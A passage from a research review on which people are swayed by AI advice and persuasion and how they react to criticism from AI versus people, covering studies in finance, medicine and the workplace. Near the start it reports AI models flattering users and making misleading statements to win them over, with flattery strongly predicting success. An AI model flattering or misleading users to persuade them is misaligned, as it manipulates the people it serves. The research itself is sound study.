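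McGuire's model predicts that people with low self-esteem should be especially vulnerable to short, blunt disagreement. Jones and colleagues found that blunt contradiction was the weaker form of influence, which complicates that prediction. Blunt contradiction could still affect people with low self-esteem more than others, but the study did not measure self-esteem.

The researchers had an AI label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against those of human coders. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. If the AI flattered the user in its opening message, the odds that it eventually persuaded them were about 2.5 times as high, after accounting for how the user had opened the conversation. Misleading statements also predicted success.

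However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random. An AI may flatter people who already seem friendly or open to persuasion, and the researchers could control for only some signs of this. The models also differed. GPT-4.5, used in the first three experiments, flattered users in 40 percent of comparable conversations, while GPT-5, used in the fourth, did so in 8 percent. If the association is causal, a compliment before a correction would make users more likely to accept the correction, whether or not it was right. The analysis does not show whether flattery works better on some people than on others.

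### People who enjoy thinking

In the first three experiments, Jones and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire that combines ten characteristics linked to being easily persuaded. Within each experiment, the total score was only weakly and inconsistently related to yielding to the AI. Across all three, participants who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to yield. That difference is small compared with the 22-point gap between people who were 50 percent and 90 percent confident in a correct answer.

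The link came mainly from one part of the questionnaire, need for cognition, which measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored higher on it yielded less, again by 3.9 points per standard deviation. After the researchers corrected for testing ten characteristics, this effect remained significant for changes in confidence and just missed significance for changes of answer (p = 0.054). People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately, but they were no harder to persuade.

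*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a large Italian study, found the opposite for need for cognition. In it, 770 adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four AI models, all on a single topic: climate change, anxiety about maths, or health misinformation. Participants opened each conversation by setting out their view in at least 50 words, and the platform added a hidden instruction asking the AI to point out any fallacies in their reasoning. Participants also saw prompts encouraging them to challenge the AI in return.

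In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, an analysis of these conversations, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that people with a higher need for cognition reported *more* change in their opinions. So did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted and more trusting of language models. Participants who began strongly convinced of their arguments rarely moved far from them over the four weeks.

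The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Jones and colleagues recorded whether people switched answers. The Italian participants rated how much a conversation had changed their views, and someone who enjoys thinking may get more out of an argument, and say so, without giving up their position. The content also differed, since most of the pressure to switch in the American experiments came from an AI that researchers had told to defend a particular answer, often a false one. Enjoying thinking could make people harder to fool and more willing to learn from fair criticism, but a proper test would have to vary the quality of the criticism.

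The result for agreeableness also conflicts with an earlier study by Nai and colleagues, in which agreeable Americans resisted counterarguments to their political views. The Italian result for extraversion fits that study better, since introverts resisted there too.

The Italian data do not support a conclusion as strong as "only psychologically susceptible humans." In one of the statistical models, traits and conversation features accounted for 17 percent of the variation in reported opinion change. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 55 percent. People therefore differed a lot in how much influence they reported, but the questionnaires captured only a modest part of the reasons.

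The sample may also have lost some of the people who matter most for questions about harm, because anyone who hated having an AI criticise their reasoning could quit. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and the researchers kept 770 after quality checks.

### Trust in AI

Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of reported opinion change in the Italian study, but general trust in AI did not predict reversals in the study by Tamura and colleagues. Part of the Italian result may be due to self-reporting, because people who describe chatbots as dependable may be more willing to say that a chatbot influenced them, whether or not their opinion changed.

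A much larger experiment supports the view that trust matters little. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans about policy proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to give their opinion either without talking to an AI or after a three-minute conversation with one. They also randomly varied whether the AI was told to argue for a side. Because some participants had no conversation, the researchers could test whether a participant's characteristics changed the effect of talking to the AI, which neither the trolley study nor the Italian one could do.

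AIs instructed to argue for a side shifted opinions by over 10 percentage points more than AIs that discussed the topic naturally, which had no detectable effect. The researchers had preregistered five characteristics that might make people more or less receptive: trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics and the range of news people followed. None made a significant difference once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Belief in the AI's neutrality and interest in politics seemed to have slight effects, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of conversation, which suggests noise.

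Even 1,523 people may be too few to rule out modest differences between groups, though the size of the effect among AIs that argued for a side makes this a fairer test than most. In the pooled results, one difference remained after correction. People were swayed less when an AI argued against their own political party, which was the reverse of what the researchers had expected. As in the older persuasion research, people may defend a view harder when it matters to who they are.

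"Trust" may also cover attitudes that are related to changes in confidence in opposite ways. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured trust in an AI's competence and emotional trust in it separately, and tested how each was related to the shift in people's confidence after an interaction. The two associations were almost equal in size but opposite in sign (standardised coefficients of 0.196 and −0.200). If that is right, a questionnaire that adds the two kinds of trust together could easily find no association. But measures that overlap heavily can take opposite signs in the same model for purely statistical reasons, so the result needs to be replicated. People who knew more about AI had less trust in its competence, but their confidence did not shift significantly more or less than other people's.

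### The evidence on age

In the Italian study, whose participants were between 18 and 69, age was not a key predictor of how much people reported changing their minds. The study therefore does not support the idea that older adults are generally easier to persuade. Older participants also reported stronger conviction in their original arguments. The older group in the trolley study was likewise more confident at the outset than the students, but it changed its answers at least as much as they did.

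Both results could be right. Many of the older adults in the trolley study were over 70, had never used a chatbot and faced a puzzle that few people have settled views about. The Italians were younger and debated familiar public issues. If the age difference appears only with an unfamiliar technology or an unfamiliar problem, it might shrink as more people reach old age having used chatbots for years.

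The trolley study's youngest participant was 19, and the Italian panel's minimum age was 18, so neither shows whether teenagers or children yield more to an AI. They might, because adolescents in the earlier experiments on peer influence were less certain of their own preferences than adults, and unsure adults yield to an AI more often. But in those experiments, teenagers were no easier than adults to persuade to gamble. A study of teenagers and chatbots would need to record whether the advice favored risk or caution, as well as how much the teenagers yielded.

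### Which differences recur

The four largest sources of evidence here line up as follows. A dash means that the study did not report a comparable test.

| Characteristic | Tamura and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | Carrillo and colleagues | Aldahoul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the answer | More yielding, clearly in one of two dilemmas | More yielding in all four experiments | – | – |
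| Trust in AI | No link | – | More reported change | No difference in effect |
| Familiarity with chatbots | No link | – | – | No difference in effect |
| Need for cognition | – | Less yielding | More reported change | – |
| Older age | More yielding in one dilemma | – | No clear link | – |

Low confidence in one's own judgement is the factor most consistently linked to susceptibility. Tamura and colleagues also cite Ikeda's earlier study of ChatGPT's advice, in which people who were less confident in their own decisions were more susceptible, and their reliance did not necessarily come from trust in AI. The results for trust, need for cognition and age vary between studies, and sometimes between questions in the same study.

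None of the four studies measured self-esteem. Carrillo and colleagues measured neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, but it was not among the traits they linked to being persuaded. It is unclear whether the small association between low self-esteem and persuasion in the older research carries over to chatbots.

Confidence in a judgement also differs from the other characteristics in the table in how much it varies within one person. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the same students averaged 91 percent confidence on four questions and 21 percent on the next, which was the last. A chatbot may easily talk a user out of an answer about probability but be unable to change the same user's mind about the rent on a café, so sorting people into confident and unconfident types would miss much of what these experiments found.

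## Experiments on expertise and AI advice

People who know a subject well are often sure of their answers, but skill, self-rated expertise and confidence don't always match. Actual skill is how often someone gets the right answer without help. Self-rated expertise is how good they believe they are in a whole field, such as personal finance. Judgement confidence is how sure they are of a particular answer, and even an excellent radiologist may be unsure about one blurred scan. Studies usually classify professionals by job title or years of experience, which are only rough guides to skill, and mostly use self-ratings for the public, so two experiments on "experts" may cover quite different people. Most of them also count only wrong answers as harm and don't measure whether anyone felt hurt or discouraged.

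### Measuring how far advice moves people

In a typical advice-taking experiment, people answer a question, see some advice and then answer again. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the café owner expects 100 customers a day, a chatbot tells her that 60 is more realistic, and she lowers her forecast to 90. She has moved her forecast by 10 out of a possible 40, so the weight is (90 − 100) / (60 − 100), or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice, 1 if she adopted it completely, and −0.25 if she raised her forecast to 110.

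*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved their estimates only about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average. Moving halfway would usually be sensible if the adviser is honest and made the estimate independently.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and can give extreme values when the two are close. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the people adopted it and half ignored it. The formula also doesn't show whether moving improved the answer. If the café turns out to get 110 customers a day, the owner who moved a quarter of the way ended up further from the truth.

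Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then do it again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far they moved towards the AI's estimates, they averaged 0.51. This score fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, so people with over 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower than people with under five. It also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in the first estimate, on a five-point scale, though that result was borderline (p = 0.05). Both factors were in the same statistical model, which suggests that experience and confidence each make people change their estimates less. Some of the change may have been unrelated to the AI, since two weeks had passed.

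The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. But pathologists also need to know whether a sample has more than 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. On that question, wrong advice led them to abandon 38 correct judgements, while correct advice led them to fix only 29 mistakes.

### People who rate themselves as experts

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes abstains, meaning it gives no advice. The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as picking a credit card. Every decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never found out whether they had been right.

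The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI that advised every time or to one that showed the message "No advice available" on two of the decisions in the middle. The instructions for the second AI explained that it gave advice only when this was likely to help, although the researchers actually picked the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, both AIs disagreed with everyone, because they always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. This is how often people accepted that recommendation:

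| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made people who rated their own expertise highly more willing to accept later advice, and seemed to make everyone else slightly less willing. The interaction was significant (p = 0.016), but the 5-point drop among people with lower self-rated expertise was not significant on its own. The study is therefore good evidence that the two groups respond differently, but weak evidence that abstention makes people with lower self-rated expertise less willing to accept advice.

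Among the self-rated experts, abstention mainly prevented a decline in how often they accepted the AI's corrections. Early on, when their first choice was poor, they accepted the correction about 60 percent of the time with either AI. Later, they accepted 67 percent of corrections from the AI that sometimes abstained and 41 percent from the one that always advised. All the advice was sound, so those whose AI always advised were by then rejecting most of the corrections that would have helped them.

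Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires confident people. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, while other participants reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point gap unexplained. Irritation might also explain part of the gap, because on two of the middle decisions, the AI that always advised recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that self-rated experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they had few people to test this on.

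The interaction disappeared when the researchers replaced self-rated expertise with the accuracy of people's first answers. People's beliefs about their ability seem to have mattered more than their actual ability.

A study of 259 clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), found a similar split by familiarity with decision-support tools. AI advice lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 12 points among those who hadn't. Withholding some of the advice restored all 9 points for the first group but only 3 of the 12 for the second. This comparison comes from a separate model for each group, not from a test for interaction.

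*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) looked at self-rated expertise in a longer conversation. The researchers had 240 American investors rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The stocks were about equally attractive, and the researchers gave the AI one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought. For some people, the AI also adapted its style to their personality, tied its arguments to circumstances such as their job and income, or did both.

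People who called themselves beginners or intermediates changed their rankings more often than people who called themselves advanced or expert (52 versus 39 percent). They also moved further towards the AI's ranking (1.40 versus 0.96 places, out of a maximum of 4). Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but two others were. The less expert group felt more influenced (5.1 versus 4.3 on a seven-point scale) and gained more confidence in their rankings (8.8 versus 4.0 points out of 100). The extra confidence is a little worrying because the researchers had assigned the AI's ranking by rotation, so its agreement wasn't evidence that a ranking was good. But no ranking was wrong, so the study can't show that moving further harmed anyone.

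Arguments tied to people's circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking, from 35 to 59 percent. Self-rated expertise did not significantly alter this effect, so there is no good evidence that personalised arguments work especially well on novices. But with 240 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in this effect between novices and experts.

In both finance studies, people who considered themselves experts were less swayed by the advice. Jones and colleagues had found that self-rated experts were no harder to persuade than other people, but their study used tricky puzzles. Most people, by contrast, have handled money for years and may feel that advice about it challenges their competence.

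### Wrong advice given to professionals

Professionals with less experience usually suffer more from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the most striking example, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 percent among the moderately experienced and from 82 to 46 percent among the very experienced. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

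The gap was even wider in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where an AI flagged harmless features on brain scans as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with its false alarms. Moderately experienced readers fell from 60 to 47 percent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. Each group had just three readers, so one unusually independent specialist could account for much of the difference. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers.

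Results in the wider literature are more mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Two found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, and another found the same for more self-confident clinicians. Five studies found that experts agreed with AI advice in general less than non-experts did, and five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement.

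Experienced doctors also accept some kinds of wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians, nearly all fully qualified, an AI that cited sources for its answers. When the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 92 percent of the time if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but only 35 percent of the time if they thought at least one did. These figures come from 48 decisions, and physicians already persuaded by the AI may have read its sources more generously. Still, professionals may find a wrong correction much harder to resist when it comes with a plausible reference.

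People who know how AI works can also be misled by its advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

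### Right advice that professionals reject

Experts' independence protects them from bad advice, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and often disagreed with an AI. Professors accepted its diagnosis in 66 percent of these disagreements, compared with 84 percent for senior residents (doctors near the end of their specialist training) and 80 percent for junior residents. When professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents. The professors were better at choosing when to reject it, but they were still wrong more often than right.

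Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancer in videos of the oesophagus. We calculated the following percentages from their counts. When the AI was right and the endoscopist had been wrong, non-experts corrected themselves in 38 percent of cases and experts in 28 percent. When the AI was wrong and the endoscopist had been right, non-experts switched to the wrong answer in 29 percent of cases and experts in 28 percent. Experts were about as likely as non-experts to follow wrong advice, and they seemed to benefit less from right advice. But only four of the endoscopists were experts, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance.

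People can make more mistakes by rejecting good AI advice than by accepting bad advice, even when they are equally prone to both. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues accepted 64 percent of the AI's right corrections and resisted 65 percent of its wrong ones. But because the AI was usually right when they disagreed, they missed 61 right corrections and gave up 17 right answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found the same imbalance in teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to take good advice, and the AI misled them 1.7 percent of the time. A strong team relied on the AI too little, and a weak one relied on it too much.

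Real experience does not always make people stubborn. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used one index to measure how far AI advice misled people and another to measure how far they clung to wrong answers despite the advice. Values above 1 indicate a problem. Medical students scored highest on both (1.4 and 1.1), and physicians with at least 11 years of experience scored lowest (0.9 and 0.68). Those physicians seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad.

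### Are novices the vulnerable group?

An experiment outside medicine shows how the answer depends on the AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In each round of 20 judgements, the AI was right on 16 and wrong on 4. We can calculate how often each group was right from the study's published averages:

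| | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Public without AI | Public with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements on which the AI was right | 75% | 82% | 78% | 89% |
| Judgements on which the AI was wrong | 48% | 30% | 46% | 20% |

Wrong advice lowered the public's accuracy by 26 points and the tutors' by 18. Right advice also helped the public more. Because the AI was usually right, the public's overall accuracy rose from 71.4 to 75.5 percent, while the tutors' rose from 69.6 to 71.6 percent. At these rates, the public would do better than the tutors with an AI that is right on more than about 58 percent of judgements, and worse with a less accurate one. The difference in overall gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), so the gains may not really differ. Without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the public, so they had little skill to justify overriding it.

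Highly skilled professionals have better reason to reject an AI's advice because, as in the earlier accuracy example, the AI is right less often when they disagree with it. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60 to 85 percent among non-specialists, while expert specialists showed no significant gain. The specialists may have had little room to improve, rather than being unwilling to take the AI's advice.

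Even so, experts can lose a lot by refusing help with hard cases. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors stand to gain the most from correct AI and lose the most from incorrect AI when checking for pneumothorax, a condition in which air leaks into the space around the lung. But emergency medicine specialists in the study also gained 42.6 points on subtle cases.

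Novices are therefore more vulnerable when an AI is often wrong. When it is usually right, the most vulnerable may be people who rate themselves as experts but are no more accurate than anyone else. Researchers could not identify these people from job titles or years of experience, and a chatbot could not identify them by accepting users' descriptions of themselves.

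## Experiments on criticism from people and machines

Psychologists can study whether criticism leaves people ashamed or less sure of their abilities by giving them a test, telling some of them that they did badly regardless of their real scores, and then asking how they feel. More recently, researchers have told some participants that the feedback came from a computer, a robot or an AI.

Telling people that they rank poorly against others is harsh pushback. When a chatbot disputes a café's sales forecast, for example, it does not normally tell the owner that 81 percent of café owners did better. These experiments may therefore produce stronger reactions than everyday disagreement would.

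### Self-esteem and reactions to failure

People with low self-esteem tend to take failure more personally. In 1995 the psychologists Jonathon Brown and Keith Dutton reported that people with low self-esteem felt worse about themselves after failing than people with high self-esteem did. They felt more ashamed and humiliated, for example. The two groups differed much less in general emotions such as unhappiness. People with low self-esteem were also more likely to treat one failure as a sign that they lacked ability in general. A café owner with low self-esteem might hear "your forecast is too high" and conclude that she is no good at business.

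People with high self-esteem are more likely to reject criticism. *Psychology researchers uncover how personality relates to rejection of negative feedback* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Heine, Schmukle and Dufner on 1,744 German adults. The researchers gave them a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, then told them at random that they had done better or worse than 80 percent of other people. Participants who were told they had done worse rated the test as less valid, the researchers as less competent and social sensitivity as less important. Participants with high self-esteem did this more, especially if they had thought of themselves as socially perceptive.

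Because the feedback was random, many of the people who doubted the test were right to do so. But someone who doubts accurate criticism from a chatbot loses the benefit of it, even if the criticism hardly upsets them.

The researchers also asked people to rate unrelated objects, such as a mug, to see whether bad news had worsened their general mood. It had, but by the same amount regardless of self-esteem. That fits Brown and Dutton's finding that self-esteem mainly affects how people feel about themselves, although rating a mug is an indirect measure of mood. A study that only asks chatbot users whether they feel good or bad could therefore miss the effect on how they feel about themselves, which varies most between users.

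Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who said they wanted to know their own strengths and weaknesses were more defensive. A user who asks a chatbot to be brutally honest may not be any more ready to hear criticism than other users.

People with low self-esteem also seem to discount signs that they have done well. In *Self-Esteem Maintenance Processes*, Josephs, Bosson and Jacobs (2003) gave 15 anagrams to 144 students from the top and bottom quarters of self-esteem. The experimenter first told everyone that improvement was the best sign of ability. About half of the students got the anagrams in order from hardest to easiest, so they solved them faster and faster. After looking at each student's results, the experimenter said either that the student had done really well on a couple of anagrams near the end or that the results were about as expected.

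Students with high self-esteem reported more improvement if their anagrams had become easier, while students with low self-esteem did not. In a pilot study, students with low self-esteem had noticed that they were getting faster as clearly as other students had, so they may see their own success without trusting it. Both groups believed the experimenter's praise. In another of the experiments, people with low self-esteem accepted their own evidence when it showed that they were doing badly.

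If this carries over to chatbots, a list of faults with no praise could affect users with low self-esteem more, because their own sense that parts of the work are good would offset it less. Accurate praise for the good parts might help them, if they consider the chatbot a knowledgeable judge.

### Praise and encouragement

Exaggerated praise can backfire with people who have low self-esteem. The psychologist Eddie Brummelman and colleagues reported in 2014 that adults gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, presumably to cheer them up. In one of their experiments, 240 children copied a painting and received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called their drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful" or gave no praise. The children then chose what to draw next. Inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to choose easier pictures and children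 with high self-esteem to choose harder ones. The researchers suggest that such praise sets a standard that children with low self-esteem fear they won't meet.

This is a qualitative interaction, with opposite effects in the two groups. The experiment involved children and a human judge, so its results may not apply to adults who use chatbots. But they suggest that a chatbot could discourage a hesitant beginner by calling a modest first draft brilliant.

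A critic who gives "wise feedback" keeps the criticism but explains that it reflects high standards and a belief that the person can meet them. In 2014 the psychologist David Yeager and colleagues tested this with 44 American seventh-graders, half of them Black and half white, whose teachers had written critical comments on their essays. Some students got their essay back with a note giving this assurance, and others got a neutral note. Among Black students, the assurance raised the share who chose to revise their essay from 17 to about 70 percent. Among white students, the share rose from 62 to 87 percent.

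Each group had about 11 students, so these percentages are very imprecise. The researchers designed the note to counter mistrust, which in their work was strongest among Black students who doubted that school treated them fairly. The experiment did not test self-esteem, so we can't infer that wise feedback works best on people who think little of themselves.

An AI can easily produce similar wording, but the effect may be weaker. In *Emotionally Enriched Feedback via Generative AI* (2024), 425 university students received AI feedback on their work, either in neutral language or with motivational elements added. The motivational version made students less angry and they considered it more useful, but it did not significantly change how much they engaged with the feedback. A teacher's note may be more convincing because the teacher knows the student and has seen what they can do, while a chatbot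 has much less basis for assuring a stranger of their ability.

### Teenagers and adults

The comparison of teenagers and adults mentioned earlier, *A comparative study of state self-esteem responses to social media feedback loops*, did not involve AI. It had 120 adolescents aged 13 to 18 and 120 adults aged 25 to 40 look at a mock social media profile. The participants imagined that the profile was their own and that the comments and likes came from people they knew. In the negative condition, the comments were critical, sarcastic or uninterested. Participants then rated their state self-esteem on a five-point scale:

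| | Positive feedback | Neutral feedback | Negative feedback | Fall from neutral to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 4.25 | 3.87 | 3.12 | 0.75 |
| Adults | 4.05 | 3.92 | 3.45 | 0.47 |

The study reports a significant interaction between age and type of feedback, but its statistical tables don't match these averages. The tables imply spreads in individual scores more than three times as large as those reported elsewhere in the study. If the averages and the smaller spreads are correct, the interaction is still significant (p ≈ 0.006).

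That overall result combines the effects of praise and criticism. The last column is the most relevant to pushback, and it shows that adolescents' self-esteem fell 0.28 points further than adults'. That difference alone is not quite significant on the same figures (p ≈ 0.09). So the study is decent evidence that teenagers' self-esteem swings more between good and bad feedback, but weaker evidence that criticism in particular hurts them more.

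The study excluded people with a psychiatric diagnosis and did not measure self-esteem beforehand, so it can't show whether a diagnosis or self-esteem changes the effect. Sarcasm from friends also threatens a person socially much more than a correction from a chatbot does. A teenager who worries about classmates' opinions may not be bothered when a chatbot disagrees.

### The same criticism from a person or a machine

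Criticism from a machine might hurt less because no person is judging. Shame usually involves the thought that someone else has seen us fall short, and a chatbot will not think less of a user or mention the failure to a colleague. But people can dismiss a human critic as biased, jealous or in a bad mood. If they think of a machine as objective, they may find its criticism harder to dismiss, and so more discouraging. A machine could therefore cause less shame but a greater loss of confidence.

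*When humans and computers induce social stress through negative feedback* (Thuillard, Adams and colleagues, 2022) describes a large 1996 meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, in which feedback of all kinds made performance worse in about a third of cases. Feedback tended to harm performance when it threatened self-esteem or contained praise, and to help when it gave the correct solution or came from a computer. But computers then were much simpler than today's chatbots, and people's attitudes to machines have changed since.

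Thuillard and colleagues ran a cleaner test with 89 students aged 18 to 35. The students attempted a very hard word puzzle. Two groups then waited five minutes for harsh written feedback, which included the remark "Seems to have had great difficulties with a rather simple task." The experimenter told one group that the feedback came from a supervisor and the other that it came from new software based on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Both groups received the same wording on paper, in a closed folder that the experimenter handed them. A third group had a break instead.

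Both kinds of feedback made students angrier and put them in a worse mood than the break did. Students also felt more stressed after feedback, although the result for the computer just missed significance (p = 0.052). The two sources did not differ detectably on any of these measures. Overall state self-esteem also did not differ detectably between the three groups.

The study may have missed a brief drop in self-esteem, because the students completed three further tasks before answering the self-esteem questions. The groups were also small, with about 30 people in each, so the study could reliably detect a difference between the two sources only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

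Students rated the computer as less fair than the supervisor. The fairness questions were about being treated with dignity, politeness and respect, so the ratings do not show that students thought the computer's assessment was less accurate. The researchers suggest that calling the source unfair may have helped students protect their self-esteem. In an earlier experiment by the same team, students who received bad results face to face often made excuses, such as having slept badly. People cannot reply to a printed report in this way, but they can reply to a chatbot, which may make its criticism feel fairer.

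An experiment with a robot produced similar results. Marx, Könczöl and colleagues (2024), in *The Critical Robot*, had 72 people aged 18 to 32 do a memory task under the supervision of either a person or Pepper, a talking robot about 1.2 metres tall. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot. Participants then heard either that they had done better than 87 percent of other people or that they had done worse than 81 percent.

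After criticism, average state self-esteem went from 3.88 to 3.86 with the robot and from 3.77 to 3.92 with the human, on a five-point scale. The source made no significant difference, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 people. Participants who dealt with the robot were more interested in the task, but they had been more interested even before they received any feedback, so the robot's novelty explains this better than its criticism does.

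Physical reactions were mixed. Heart rates were lower overall with the robot, as you'd expect if people felt less judged. One measure of sweating was also lower when the robot gave praise, but it was about the same for criticism from either source. Marx and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which rejection by a robot lowered people's self-esteem, compared with acceptance or no social feedback, so people can apparently feel hurt by a machine even when they know it has no opinion of them.

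### Shame and self-efficacy at work

Larger experiments on workplace feedback do find differences. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, ran three with 772 employees in total. In the first two, employees imagined receiving a report that put their work in the bottom 30 percent of their department. In the third, they suggested ideas for an office coffee area and were ranked in the bottom 30 percent for creativity, whatever they had written. The criticism came from either a manager or an AI system. These are the average ratings afterwards, on five-point scales:

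| | Shame after manager's criticism | Shame after AI's criticism | Self-efficacy after manager's criticism | Self-efficacy after AI's criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (293 Chinese employees) | 3.59 | 3.34 | 2.61 | 2.37 |
| Experiment 2 (207 American employees) | 3.47 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 2.63 |
| Experiment 3 (272 Chinese employees) | 3.04 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.46 |

In all three experiments, criticism from the AI caused less shame than criticism from a person but left people with lower self-efficacy. The differences in shame were modest (d of about 0.2 to 0.4), while those in self-efficacy ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. This is the best evidence here that both ideas about machine criticism are partly right.

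The experiments had no group without criticism, so they can't show how far self-efficacy fell from its usual level. They also don't show that the AI's criticism made people give up more. Li and colleagues asked how likely participants were to withdraw from work, for example by thinking about being absent. In the American experiment, lower shame reduced the intention to withdraw by about 0.10 points and lower self-efficacy raised it by about 0.12, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With the remaining difference between the two sources included, people who imagined the AI's criticism were about 0.3 points less inclined to withdraw than those who imagined a person's.

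In the third experiment, the researchers also tested whether knowledge of AI changed the effect. They gave participants a quiz about AI and told them, at random, that they had scored better than either 90 percent or 10 percent of other people. Among those who believed they knew a lot, self-efficacy was 2.40 after the AI's criticism and 3.07 after the manager's. Among those who believed they knew little, it was 2.52 and 2.61. Li and colleagues conclude that people who know more about AI find its feedback more credible, and so more damaging.

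Believing they knew a lot about AI barely changed how capable people felt after the AI's criticism (2.40 against 2.52), but it made them feel considerably more capable after the manager's (3.07 against 2.61). Being told that you did better than 90 percent of people is also a compliment, so another possible reading is that the compliment protected people's confidence from a manager's criticism but not from an AI's. If so, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of a recent success than about the effect of knowledge of AI.

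*Shame or Anger?* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), from another Chinese team, found a similar result for shame and also a difference in anger. In the study, 265 employees read about a fictional worker criticized by a manager or an AI and judged how that worker would feel. They expected much more shame after the manager's criticism (3.57 against 2.88 out of 5) and slightly more anger after the AI's (2.25 against 2.05). Calculated from those averages, the effect sizes (d) are about 0.9 for shame and 0.3 for anger.

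These are guesses about somebody else's feelings, and even the higher anger score is well below the middle of the scale. The students in the study by Thuillard and colleagues, who believed the harsh feedback was about their own work, were no angrier at the computer than at the supervisor. People may have a stereotype of how workers react to an AI boss that doesn't match how they would react themselves.

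Liao and colleagues also surveyed 659 employees at nine Chinese companies. Criticism from a manager was less strongly linked to shame among employees who trusted the manager, and criticism from an AI was more strongly linked to anger among those who disliked decisions by algorithms. Since the survey did not assign criticism at random, it can't show that the criticism caused these feelings. The correlation between shame and efforts to improve one's job was 0.86, so high that the questionnaire may not have separated the two.

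### Learning from an AI's criticism

People may still learn from criticism that hurts. *To learn or not learn from AI?* (Turel, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which 1,766 people received new insights along with positive or negative feedback from an AI or a human. People remembered the insights better when negative feedback came from the AI rather than a human, but the source made no difference when the feedback was positive.

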